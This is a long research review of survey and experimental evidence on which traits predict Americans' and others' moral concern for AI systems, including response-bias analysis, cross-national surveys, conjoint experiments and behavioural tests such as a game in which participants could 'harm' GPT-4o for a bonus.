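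Random answering explains the differences no better. It pulls averages towards the scale's midpoint of 4, but the Ipsos averages for caution and threat (4.82 and 4.72) are further from the midpoint than the Prolific averages (4.51 and 4.47). A habit of choosing high ratings regardless of the question could raise all six indices. Checking for this would require individual answers, for instance to see whether the same people give every kind of machine the top rating.

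A better way to measure yes-saying is to ask opposite versions of a question. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, randomly showed people either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation. Without yes-saying, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting its negation. The two shares differed by about 12 percentage points on average on the survey marketplace Lucid, now part of Cint, and by 5 on Bovitz-Forthright, a higher-quality panel. Pew's 2024 respondents also came from Lucid, so Mercer's figures may not apply to the AIMS panels.

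### How bad answers create false predictors

Cruz and colleagues also found that yes-saying increased with education on Lucid but not on Bovitz, so researchers who surveyed only Lucid might have concluded that highly educated people are unusually prone to it. The most likely reason for the difference is that some Lucid respondents claimed postgraduate degrees they didn't have and also agreed with whatever they saw. Restricting the Lucid sample to people who passed every attention check weakened the association but did not remove it.

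In AIMS, insincere answers are most likely to distort the results for age, because insincere respondents often claim to be young. In the survey that Mercer analyses, 10 percent of supposed 18- to 29-year-olds were heavy yes-sayers. If 10 percent of supposedly young respondents and 5 percent of everyone else chose 7 on every item of a scale, and all other respondents averaged 4, the young would appear 0.15 points more concerned even with no real age difference. Younger people also showed more concern in the 2022 Prolific survey, so the age difference in AIMS is less likely to be entirely false, although careless answering occurs on Prolific too.

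Yes-saying can also create correlations between two opinion scales. Let c be the share of people who always choose the top answer, d the distance from everyone else's average to that answer, and s the standard deviation among everyone else. If the two scales are otherwise unrelated and have the same average and spread, their correlation becomes

r = c(1 − c)d² ÷ [(1 − c)s² + c(1 − c)d²]

With c = 0.07, d = 3 and s = 1.5, this gives a correlation of 0.22. Yes-sayers could therefore account for part of the association between techno-animism and AS Treatment, but probably not all of it. Techno-animism was also one of the strongest predictors in the 2022 survey, where a high score on the main outcome meant less concern for AI.

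Random answers usually weaken the correlation between two scales. Suppose two scales from 1 to 7 correlate at 0.50 among attentive people, who average 4 on both with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 10 percent of the sample answers at random, the correlation falls to about 0.42. But if attentive people average 2 on both scales, with a standard deviation of 1, the same share of random answers can make two unrelated scales correlate at about 0.22. The random answerers average 4 on each scale, so they look like a group that holds both unpopular opinions.

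Studies of careless respondents find evidence of both effects. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, surveyed 1,112 Turkish university students on paper and told them to choose "Neutral" on one item. Eleven percent chose something else. These students' other answers showed signs of yes-saying, but removing the students from the data made the scale's correlations with related measures slightly stronger, so careless answers in that survey had mainly made real relationships look weaker.

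### Which sample is nearer the truth

The Ipsos sample is probably more representative of the public, because it matches the census on education as well as on age, sex and race. Prolific respondents may answer more attentively, however. Douglas and colleagues classed 68 percent of Prolific users as high-quality respondents, compared with 53 percent on Qualtrics, using criteria such as attention checks and completion time. They did not test the AIMS panels, but the trade-off between representativeness and answer quality seems general. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a comparison of 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative, but that people in them often gave less valid answers.

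Screening out insincere respondents can make an estimate less accurate. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent each in the 2024 election, which was 2 points too low for Trump and correct for Harris. Removing people who failed the trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, which was further from the result. Sincere respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and insincere ones had partly offset this because they disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, the winner.

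If careless answers inflate the Ipsos average for moral concern for AI and Prolific users are unusually unconcerned, the true average lies between Prolific's 2.51 and Ipsos's 2.94. But both samples consist of people who chose to take online surveys, and if such people are unusually sympathetic to machines, the true average could be below both figures. Pauketat and colleagues don't say which source is better and stress the practical trade-offs, with Ipsos costing roughly 40 to 50 percent more and taking perhaps twice as long.

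Asking a randomly recruited panel the same questions would provide a much better benchmark. Including some statements in opposite versions would also show how much of any remaining difference comes from respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

### Averages and predictors

The published comparison tests whether the two samples have different averages, not whether the same traits predict concern in both. One regression includes demographics and which sample each respondent came from, but it estimates a single slope per trait across both samples. The decomposition uses separate slopes for each sample, but the published table does not report them.

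Two samples can have very different averages and still have identical slopes, but this can't be assumed. Thompson warns that adjusting for demographics is not enough to make relationships found in opt-in samples trustworthy, and recommends checking whether they generalise.

Researchers could use the AIMS data to check whether each trait predicts moral concern differently in the two samples. Both datasets are public, and a regression on the combined data could include an interaction between the sample and each trait. The standard error of the difference between two standardised slopes would be about 0.04, so the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.11. The test would work less well for education, because only about 11 people in the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with about 114 in the Ipsos sample.

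## Surveys by other research groups and in other countries

Other teams in the United States have found, as the AIMS researchers did, that liberals, younger adults and frequent users of AI are more willing to protect it. Almost no other teams have measured the beliefs that best predict concern in AIMS, such as techno-animism. Surveys outside the United States mostly measure whether people think AI is conscious, not whether they would care about it if it were.

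### Politics, age and use of AI

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,270 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample leaned liberal (48 percent, against 28 percent conservative), and the paper reports no survey weights. Participants rated eleven possible rights for future AI programs or robots from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, they supported only protection from cruel treatment and rejected the other ten, including the rights to sue, to hold assets and to stay switched on.

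People over 34 scored at least 0.28 points lower than younger people, and conservatives scored at least 0.21 points lower than liberals and moderates. The political gap is about 5 percent of the scale's range. In the 2024 AIMS data, being two steps closer to the conservative end went with a score about 0.32 points lower on AS Treatment, which runs from 1 to 7, so that gap is also about 5 percent of the range. People who felt more positive about robots also supported more rights.

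Support for these rights only partly measures moral concern. The statements did not specify that the machines were sentient, and someone might want an AI to hold assets only so that a court can fine it. Even the right against cruelty comes from an argument that people who abuse robots may become violent towards other people.

Lima and colleagues repeated the survey with 164 people whom the company Qualtrics had matched to the population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the eleven rights similarly (a rank correlation of 0.86 before participants read any information about legal rights). This agreement covers only which rights are popular, and 164 people are too few to test whether age and politics predict support in the same way in both samples.

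In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults recruited through Prolific's representative-sample option, and they describe no further weighting. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups, including sentient AI, described as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". Sentient AI received an average rating of 50, close to corporations (48) and far below animals (73). About a third of participants leaned towards counting some sentient AIs as persons, and about a third towards letting them bring lawsuits.

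Martínez and Winter tested only one trait, politics. Liberals wanted significantly more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, but the size of the difference is unclear. The published coefficient of 47.9 per step on a seven-step political scale is probably the regression's intercept, because it would put strong liberals nearly 290 points above strong conservatives on a 100-point scale. If the published p-value of 0.000015 is for the effect of politics, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 in a sample of this size, or less than 2 percent of the variance.

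The coefficient for personhood is plausible (0.098 in log-odds) and implies that support rises from about 27 percent among strong conservatives to about 40 percent among strong liberals. Politics did not significantly predict support for letting AI sue (p = 0.226), and Martínez and Winter infer that people rely less on empathy when they judge who may go to court. The contrast doesn't justify this inference, because a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. If the two coefficients had equal standard errors, the one for lawsuits would be about 0.04, and chance could easily explain the difference.

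The most useful outside check is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 825 American adults on Prolific in May 2024, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation but no reported weights. It also surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. Respondents said whether society should protect the welfare of six groups "for their own sake", which is close to asking about moral concern directly. The groups included AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view, and AI systems without it.

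Dreksler and colleagues related the answers to age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of generative AI. In both samples, right-wing respondents were less supportive of protecting AI systems with subjective experience. Among the public, people who used AI more often were more supportive, and older people were less willing to give such systems autonomy or "computing rights", such as access to energy. Women were more supportive than men of protecting animals and the environment, but the researchers report no such difference for AI.

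These regressions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. With five traits and about 38 outcomes, they ran roughly 190 tests in each sample, of which nine or ten would be significant by chance. The result for politics is the most believable because three other research programmes had already found the same thing.

The result for AI use is harder to attribute to compassion. Frequent users were also more supportive of protecting businesses, and of protecting AI systems that have no subjective experience and so cannot suffer. They were less likely to agree that AI systems with subjective experience should be accountable for their actions, which counts against a general tendency to agree with survey statements as the explanation. They were also more supportive of developing such systems and less likely to think them dangerous. A general fondness for technology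 would explain all of these answers and the AIMS results on exposure.

### Believing that AI is conscious and caring if it is

In a study published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents, chosen to roughly match the population on age and gender, to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 percent attributed at least some consciousness to it, and people who used such tools more often were more likely to do so. Colombatto told Imprint, the University of Waterloo's student newspaper, that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see ChatGPT as a tool. Using ChatGPT may lead people to believe it is conscious, or people who already believe this may be more inclined to use it.

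A later Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, asked 1,736 members of a nationwide online panel a similar question, and 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. In exploratory analyses, older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, while right-leaning respondents attributed slightly more consciousness.

The widest survey, which covers more than 70 countries, comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that consults the public about AI. In its *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, 36.3 percent of participants said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The table shows these figures beside two other American results.

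| Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, 1 to 100 | 300 Americans | 67% attribute some |
| ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, 1 to 100 | 1,736 Poles | 74% attribute some |
| Probability that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | American public on Prolific | Median 5%, average 16% |
| Whether any existing AI is sentient | National AIMS sample, 2024 | 17% say yes |
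| Ever felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious | People in over 70 countries | 36% say yes |

The figures conflict less than they appear to. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a 2025 study that used the same kind of scale, defined a rating of 1 as meaning that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences". Someone who answers 5 is nearly sure that it has none, yet counts as attributing some consciousness to it. In AIMS, the same person would probably answer "no" or "not sure". The global question is an even weaker test of belief in AI consciousness, because a person can feel that a chatbot understood them without concluding that it is conscious.

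A trait that predicts whether people attribute consciousness to AI does not necessarily predict moral concern for it. Right-leaning Poles attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT, whereas right-leaning Americans are less willing to protect conscious AI. These findings come from different countries and different questions, but the 2024 AIMS data show a similar pattern within the United States. In that survey, conservatives were less protective of sentient AI, but they did not see less mind in current machines or report less concern for them.

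Suppose a person's concern for an existing machine equals the probability they assign to its being conscious, times how much they would care if it were. A liberal who puts the probability at 20 percent and would care 60 out of 100 has a concern of 12. A conservative who puts it at 25 percent and would care 48 out of 100 also has a concern of 12. A survey that measured only concern for existing machines would find no political difference, even though the two disagree about both the probability of consciousness and how much they would care.

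However, people may not scale their moral concern by the probability that an AI system is conscious. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67 percent. Someone with that threshold who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that today's systems qualify should have no concern for them. If people use such thresholds, traits that predict concern for conscious AI would predict little about how people treat real machines until many more people believed that those machines were conscious.

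AI researchers put the probability that AI will never have subjective experience at 29 percent on average, compared with the public's 37 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for protecting the welfare of AI systems that do have subjective experience, and researchers were less supportive of computing rights (35 percent agreed, compared with 49 percent of the public). People who study AI for a living are therefore not unusually protective of it, unless the researchers who replied, only 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation, were untypical.

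None of the five traits predicted when the public expected AI to have subjective experience. But the test was weak, because respondents could name any year, and a few distant ones can hide a real trend. For one version of the question, the standard deviation was 463 years. The medians for researchers avoid this problem. Researchers who used generative AI more than once a day gave a median year of 2043 for a 50 percent chance of subjective experience, compared with 2088 for those who had tried it and stopped, though there were only 27 people in the second group.

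An average can also hide opposite reactions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's conversation led some people to see more consciousness in it and others to see less. A trait with opposite effects on different people could likewise have a coefficient near zero.

### Countries, cultures and religion

Differences between countries look much larger than those between groups of Americans. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people whether they agreed that AI is a "well-oiled machine" without consciousness. Agreement ranged from 93 to 100 percent in Arabic-speaking regions and from 19 to 22 percent in Southern Europe.

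The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds of questions that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. If each person took part once, each round averaged about 12 people per country. Even so, random error is unlikely to produce a gap of more than 70 points between groups of a few dozen people. But respondents may be untypical of their regions in different ways, and "consciousness" may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The Project also presents this gap as an example of how wide the gaps can be, so the typical gap must be smaller. Its data are public, so researchers could test whether age, religion or use of AI explains any of the variation.

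The evidence from East Asia covers attitudes related to moral concern, but not moral concern itself. Dreksler and colleagues cite several studies in which people in countries such as China and Japan attributed more mind to robots than people in Western countries did. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes a newer study in which East Asian participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Western participants did. Psychologists have proposed two explanations, a greater readiness to see spirits or human qualities in technology and more everyday contact with it.

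Neither explanation guarantees more moral concern. Martínez and Winter cite earlier surveys in Japan, China, Thailand and the United States in which only a minority supported legal rights for robots. A person can enjoy a chatbot's company, and even think it has a spirit, without wanting it to have rights. To test the idea, a survey would have to ask people in several countries about both techno-animism and moral concern, and no published survey appears to do so.

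The few results on religion are mixed. Dreksler and colleagues found that more religious AI researchers were slightly less willing to say that AI systems with subjective experience deserve the same respect as people. In the American public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating and banning such systems. This could reflect fear of the systems, concern for them, or a belief that humans should not create minds. In AIMS, non-religious people saw slightly more need for advocacy on behalf of future AIs.

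Comparisons across countries can also make a trait's association with moral concern appear to run in the wrong direction. For example, religious people in each of two hypothetical countries might rate AI half a point lower than non-religious people do.

| | Share religious | Average, religious | Average, non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 80% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
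| Both combined | 50% | 3.3 | 3.2 |

With equal numbers of respondents from each country, religious people appear to rate AI slightly higher overall because most of them live in the country where everyone rates it higher.

*Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of the World Values Survey, subtracts the weighted average for a person's country from that person's score on each trait, then divides by the typical spread within countries. Its coefficients therefore compare people with others in the same country. The study includes religiosity as a predictor, but the outcome it measures is people's general evaluation of AI, which may have little to do with whether they would care if a machine suffered.

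Subtracting the national average removes the effect of anything a whole country shares, such as an animist tradition, so this method cannot show whether living in a country with such a tradition matters. Researchers would have to put the national averages back into the regression to test that. With a dozen countries, they would in effect have twelve observations for that question, however many people they surveyed.

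### Predictors that only one team has tested

The predictors fall into three groups: those that several teams have found, those whose direction varies, and those for which nearly all the evidence comes from the Sentience Institute.

| Trait | Concern for AI | Belief that AI has a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by several teams** | | |
| Liberal politics | More support for protection in AIMS and three other surveys | No more in AIMS, slightly less in Poland |
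| Use of AI or exposure to it | More in AIMS and one other survey | More in AIMS and one other survey |
| **Direction varies** | | |
| Younger age | More on direct questions, but less on some AIMS forecasts | More in AIMS and Poland |
| Religiosity | Depends on the question | Little evidence |
| **Mostly one team** | | |
| Female gender | Slightly more in AIMS | Little evidence |
| Techno-animism | More | More |
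| Low substratism | More | More |
| Vegan diet | More in AIMS in 2021 | Little evidence |

Politics is the best-established predictor in the first column, but a weak one. The strongest associations are in the last group. The only comparable outside test of any of them is the shop experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which did not measure moral concern.

So much of the evidence comes from the Sentience Institute that its stake in expanding moral concern matters. Preregistration makes it hard to pick out favorable results afterwards, and critics can rerun the regressions on the data Pauketat and colleagues published. But neither safeguard shows how respondents would have answered differently worded questions.

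Support for banning sentient AI has differed between surveys. Dreksler and colleagues found that 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. In the AIMS survey of Prolific users later the same year, 57 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Both teams recruited through Prolific, so the source of respondents is unlikely to explain the difference.

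The answer scale explains part of the difference. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, while the AIMS percentages cover only people who chose to agree or disagree. Excluding people who took no side raises Dreksler and colleagues' figure from 31 to 43 percent (31 ÷ 72). The remaining 14 points could come from the choice between "sentient" and "subjective experience", the surrounding questions or the description of the ban. Research teams make all these choices before collecting data, and none of them requires bias on either side.

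The other teams are also less independent than the number of surveys suggests. Caviola, who worked on the survey of AI researchers, ran the Emma study with Ali Ladak, one of the AIMS researchers. Two of his co-authors on the survey of AI researchers, the philosophers David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo, also helped write *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper arguing that AI companies should prepare for the possibility that their systems matter morally. Researchers who doubt that AI welfare is a real issue would provide a stronger test, ideally by working with the AIMS team on a questionnaire that both sides accept in advance.

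## Experiments and behaviour compared with survey answers

Survey predictors describe the respondents, but moral concern also depends on which machine they have in mind. Questionnaires also can't show whether respondents would act on their answers. Experiments and studies of behaviour help with both problems.

### Judges and targets

In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) examined how much moral concern depends on the person judging (the judge) and how much on the entity being judged (the target). They used variance component analysis, which separates the variation in ratings due to judges from the variation due to targets.

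| | Robot dog | Chatbot | Vacuum cleaner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The squared distances of the nine ratings from the overall average, 5, add up to 36. If each person gave every machine their own average rating, the squared distances would add up to 3 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 24, so differences between judges account for 24 ÷ 36, or 67 percent. The same calculation with the machines' averages gives 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6, so differences between machines account for 17 percent. The remaining 17 percent comes from interactions between judge and target. For example, Person 1 rates machines two points below average overall, and the robot dog gets one point more than average, so Person 1 would be expected to give it a 4, but the actual rating is 5.

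Jaeger and Wilks ran two studies with a total of 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Differences between the people judging, differences between the targets they judged, and interactions between the two each explained a substantial share of the variance in moral concern. The interactions explained as much as either judges or targets. The paper's abstract mentions nonhuman animals but not AI, and the shares could be quite different for machines.

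The published AIMS results allow a rough version of the analysis for AI. In 2021, the kind of machine accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in moral concern, with an F statistic of 161. When 1,232 people each rate eleven machines, F is 1,231 times the machines' share divided by the leftover share, so the leftover share is

1,231 × 5 ÷ 161 = 38 percent

and differences between respondents' own averages make up the remaining 57 percent. For these ratings, then, it mattered far more who was judging than which machine they judged, which is a good reason to study predictors.

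Some of the 57 percent probably reflects a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The eleven machines are also fairly similar, so adding a child and a rock to the list would greatly increase the targets' share. The remaining 38 percent combines real interactions with noise, and the two can't be separated because nobody rated the same machine twice. Interactions can also hide predictors, since a trait that goes with more concern for robot dogs and less for chatbots could have a coefficient near zero in an index that averages the two.

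### Eleven features in random combinations

A conjoint experiment measures how much each feature of a target affects people's choices. Researchers describe targets by several features at once and vary those features at random. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, ran one with 1,163 Americans on Prolific. Each participant saw thirteen pairs of artificial beings and chose which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of eleven features, such as how much the being expresses emotions ("not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent").

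Because the level of each feature was random, beings that expressed emotions did not differ systematically from the others in any other listed feature. The effect of a feature is therefore the difference between how often participants chose beings with it and how often they chose beings without it. For example, participants chose beings that act on moral judgments "to a great extent" about 62 percent of the time, and beings that do so "not at all" about 38 percent of the time. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

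| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Social companion (compared with other purposes) | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
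| Intelligent (compared with somewhat intelligent) | 8.4 |

All eleven features made harming the AI seem more wrong. Four of the top five involve treating people well or responding to their feelings, which Ladak and colleagues call prosociality. The researchers suggest that people see AI as threatening and give it the most moral consideration only if it shows good intentions.

That explanation is plausible, but a machine that expresses emotions and acts on moral judgments also seems more likely to have a mind. The researchers described only behaviour, so participants could infer feelings from it. When another 20 people were asked to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen AIs whose features made them seem more human. Asking about a machine with rich emotions and hostile aims would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the features covered hostility.

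People's opinions about which features matter did not fully match their choices. In a pretest, a different group rated cooperation as the most important of 24 features and language as fourth. In the experiment, cooperation had a smaller effect than moral judgment or emotion expression, and language had one of the weaker effects.

The design can't show how much anyone cares. A participant who thought it was fine to destroy any machine still had to choose thirteen times, and those choices counted as much as those of a committed defender of AI rights. The experiment therefore removes the differences in participants' overall concern that dominate the AIMS ratings.

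### From a vacuum cleaner to a robot puppy

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked about real AI systems. Each of their 975 American participants rated 13 entities chosen at random from a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant and a corporation. Two questions measured moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged, by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much it deserves moral concern. Other questions measured agency and experience. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

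Among the AI systems, average moral patiency scores ranged from 18 for the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba to 36 for Jennie, a robot puppy. A rock averaged 12 and an adult human 95. Every AI system scored below an ant. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock in its perceived capacity for pleasure and pain.

The four AI systems to which people attributed the most moral patiency were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and a self-driving Tesla. All four have bodies, which fits the conjoint experiment, although the Tesla is hardly human-like. A supplementary analysis suggested that concern about the cost of damaging someone's car was unlikely to explain the results.

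Perceived minds explain only part of the differences in moral patiency. Among the AI systems, ten more points of perceived experience were associated with 4.3 more points of moral patiency, and ten more points of agency with 2.0. Together, they explained 18 percent of the variance. Jennie scored 12 points higher than Roomba on experience, which predicts about 5 more points of moral patiency, but the actual gap was 17.5. Agency can't account for the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency score of all the AI systems. Perhaps people dislike the idea of hurting something that looks like a puppy.

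Across all 26 entities, perceived mind and whether the entity was an AI accounted for 48 percent of the variance in moral patiency. The same model gives a rough test of substratism, the discounting of machines because they are machines. With perceived agency at 30 and perceived experience at 10, it predicts about 13 fewer points of moral patiency for an AI system than for another entity with the same scores. The gap could reflect substratism, but the other entities include a river, which people want to protect although they see almost no mind in it. A fairer test would compare a machine and an animal with equal perceived experience, but no AI system in the study came close to the animals on that measure.

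The study also supports the AIMS finding on exposure. People who interacted with AI or read about it more often rated AI systems slightly higher on moral patiency, by 1.8 points per step on a six-point scale, even when perceived mind was held fixed. The two studies share some authors and use similar exposure questions, so this is not a fully independent replication.

### What the word "sentient" adds

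In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked about "sentient robots/AIs" in the main AIMS survey and about "robots/AIs" in the supplement. Ten statements were otherwise the same in both, and the table shows agreement with eight of them.

| Statement | Robots/AIs | Sentient robots/AIs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 |
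| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
| They belong in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 |
| Would consider demonstrating against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| Support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

Across all ten statements, agreement averaged about 12 points higher when the statement included "sentient". But the two versions appeared in separate surveys, without random assignment. One of these surveys, the supplement, ran slightly later and asked more about the dangers of AI.

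Both surveys asked three of the same questions about bans, and support was between 4.5 and 8 points higher in the supplement. Since results can differ this much between the surveys even when the word "sentient" is neither added nor removed, that word may not explain the whole 12-point difference.

The word "sentient" probably has some effect, since the gap varies so much between statements. Damaging or reprogramming a machine is much easier to condemn if the machine can suffer, and those statements have some of the largest gaps. "Exploitation" already suggests a victim, which may be why adding "sentient" changed little there, although "torturing" also suggests one and still has a large gap. Researchers could measure the word's effect by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

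### Changing what people believe

The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* come closer to testing whether beliefs about machine minds cause moral concern. Across four experiments, 2,702 Prolific users read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. The first experiment randomly varied whether Corion was autonomous, the second whether it was sentient, and the last two varied both.

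An autonomous Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. A sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" when a breeze cooled the room. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about robots and AIs in general, including the AIMS questions about treatment and harm.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Those for the third and fourth experiments are calculated from the published F statistics.

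| Outcome | Sentience (experiments 2, 3, 4) | Autonomy (experiments 1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 2.14, 2.49, 1.97 | 1.47, 0.82, 0.71 |
| Moral treatment of AI | 0.24, 0.41, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.22, 0.24 |
| Fairness to AI | 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.14, 0.18 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.32, not significant, not significant | 0.28, 0.24, 0.11 |

The experiments changed people's beliefs about Corion much more than their moral attitudes. In the second experiment, Corion's perceived sentience rose from 6 to 69 out of 100, while support for treating AI well rose by only about 0.34 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.054).

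In AIMS, mind perception correlates at 0.51 with the belief that advocacy for AI rights will be necessary. If this correlation were entirely causal, raising mind perception by two standard deviations would raise the outcome by about one standard deviation. The experiment's effects on moral treatment were less than half as large. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants learned about one imaginary assistant, Corion, and then answered questions about all AIs. Asking whether it would be wrong to harm Corion would have been a more direct test.

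The researchers conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the evidence for this is weaker than their meta-analysis suggests. Its average effects, 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, cover seven outcomes, including how sentient and autonomous Corion seemed. For moral treatment alone, the averages weighted by experiment size are 0.31 and 0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain.

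This result fits poorly with mind perception theory, which predicts that feelings should matter much more than self-direction. The theory could still explain it if autonomous machines also seem more sentient. In the first experiment, describing autonomy alone raised Corion's perceived sentience by about 30 points. But in the fourth, people who read that Corion was autonomous and felt nothing supported better treatment of AI than did people who read that it was neither autonomous nor sentient. Autonomy therefore seems to matter even when a machine is described as having no feelings, unless participants didn't believe the description.

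Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Describing an AI as autonomous increased both fear and moral concern, which a simple trade-off between the two would not predict.

Researchers have also tested a few other beliefs by changing them. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people an argument that robots can have minds, comfort with robots rose, but donations to a charity for robots did not clearly increase. In a 2020 survey, Lima and colleagues had each participant read one of four texts correcting misconceptions about AI rights. Anthis and colleagues report that the texts significantly increased support for these rights, especially the text with examples of nonhumans that already have rights and duties. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. A text about existing law could also persuade people without convincing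 them that machines have more of a mind.

The most relevant evidence on social closeness is about discrimination. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* cites experiments in which people's discrimination against robots depended on whether the robots were presented as members of their own group or another. This supports the idea that group boundaries matter, but people can discriminate less against a robot teammate without caring about its welfare.

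No experiment appears to have changed people's techno-animism, substratism or general tendency to anthropomorphise and then measured their moral concern for AI. An experiment on substratism would be especially useful because it could show whether substratism is anything more than low moral concern. For instance, researchers could randomly assign people to read an argument that what a mind is made of has no moral importance, then measure all participants' moral concern for a machine they have been told can suffer.

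### From answers to conduct

Spence, Edwards and Edwards (2018), in *Attitudes, Prior Interaction, And Petitioner Credibility Predict Support*, tested willingness to sign a petition for robot rights, which is closer to behaviour than an ordinary survey answer. According to Anthis and colleagues, 167 undergraduates watched a video in which either a person or a robot asked them to sign, and 46 percent said they would.

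Students were more likely to agree if they had less negative attitudes towards robots, had interacted with robots before, or found the petitioner more credible. Gender did not significantly predict the answer. Whether the petitioner was a human or a robot made no significant difference either, but with about 84 students per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 points.

Agreeing to sign is only a statement of intent, and signing requires no sacrifice. Participants in the 2022 trait survey donated real money, but mostly to animal charities. A better test would require people to give something up to benefit a machine.

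*Moral Concern for AI* reports a behavioural test called the AI Harm Game. In each of three rounds, 498 Americans chose whether to "harm" GPT-4o for a small bonus. GPT-4o vividly simulated suffering if they did and expressed gratitude if they refused. Participants were generally sceptical that AI can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds, and less often in later rounds.

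People may refuse the bonus for reasons other than moral concern. Reading a long description of agony is unpleasant whether or not anyone is in agony, and being thanked is pleasant. Some participants may have harmed the AI in the first round out of curiosity, which would also help explain why they did so less often later. Researchers could measure how much the discomfort of reading matters by running a version in which taking the bonus produced an equally unpleasant text about something else.

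The traits associated with harming the AI only partly match those that predict concern in surveys. Women were more reluctant to harm it, which fits their slightly greater support for AI welfare in AIMS. But older participants were also more reluctant, whereas older people usually show less concern for AI in surveys. A small bonus may matter less to older people, or a particular chatbot's pleading may affect them more than an abstract question about robots does.

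Participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI for a bonus. This fits earlier evidence that people higher on psychopathy attribute less experience to others, but selfish people might take the bonus no matter who was harmed. Adding a condition in which taking the bonus harmed another person would show which traits predict willingness to harm AI in particular.

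Researchers could test whether stated concern predicts behaviour by giving people the AIMS questions a week before the game. With 498 participants, they would probably detect a correlation as small as 0.13. Even a weak correlation would not make the survey answers worthless. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote for compulsory recycling although few recycle before it is compulsory. Someone might likewise take a bonus for upsetting a chatbot and still vote for a law against mistreating sentient machines.
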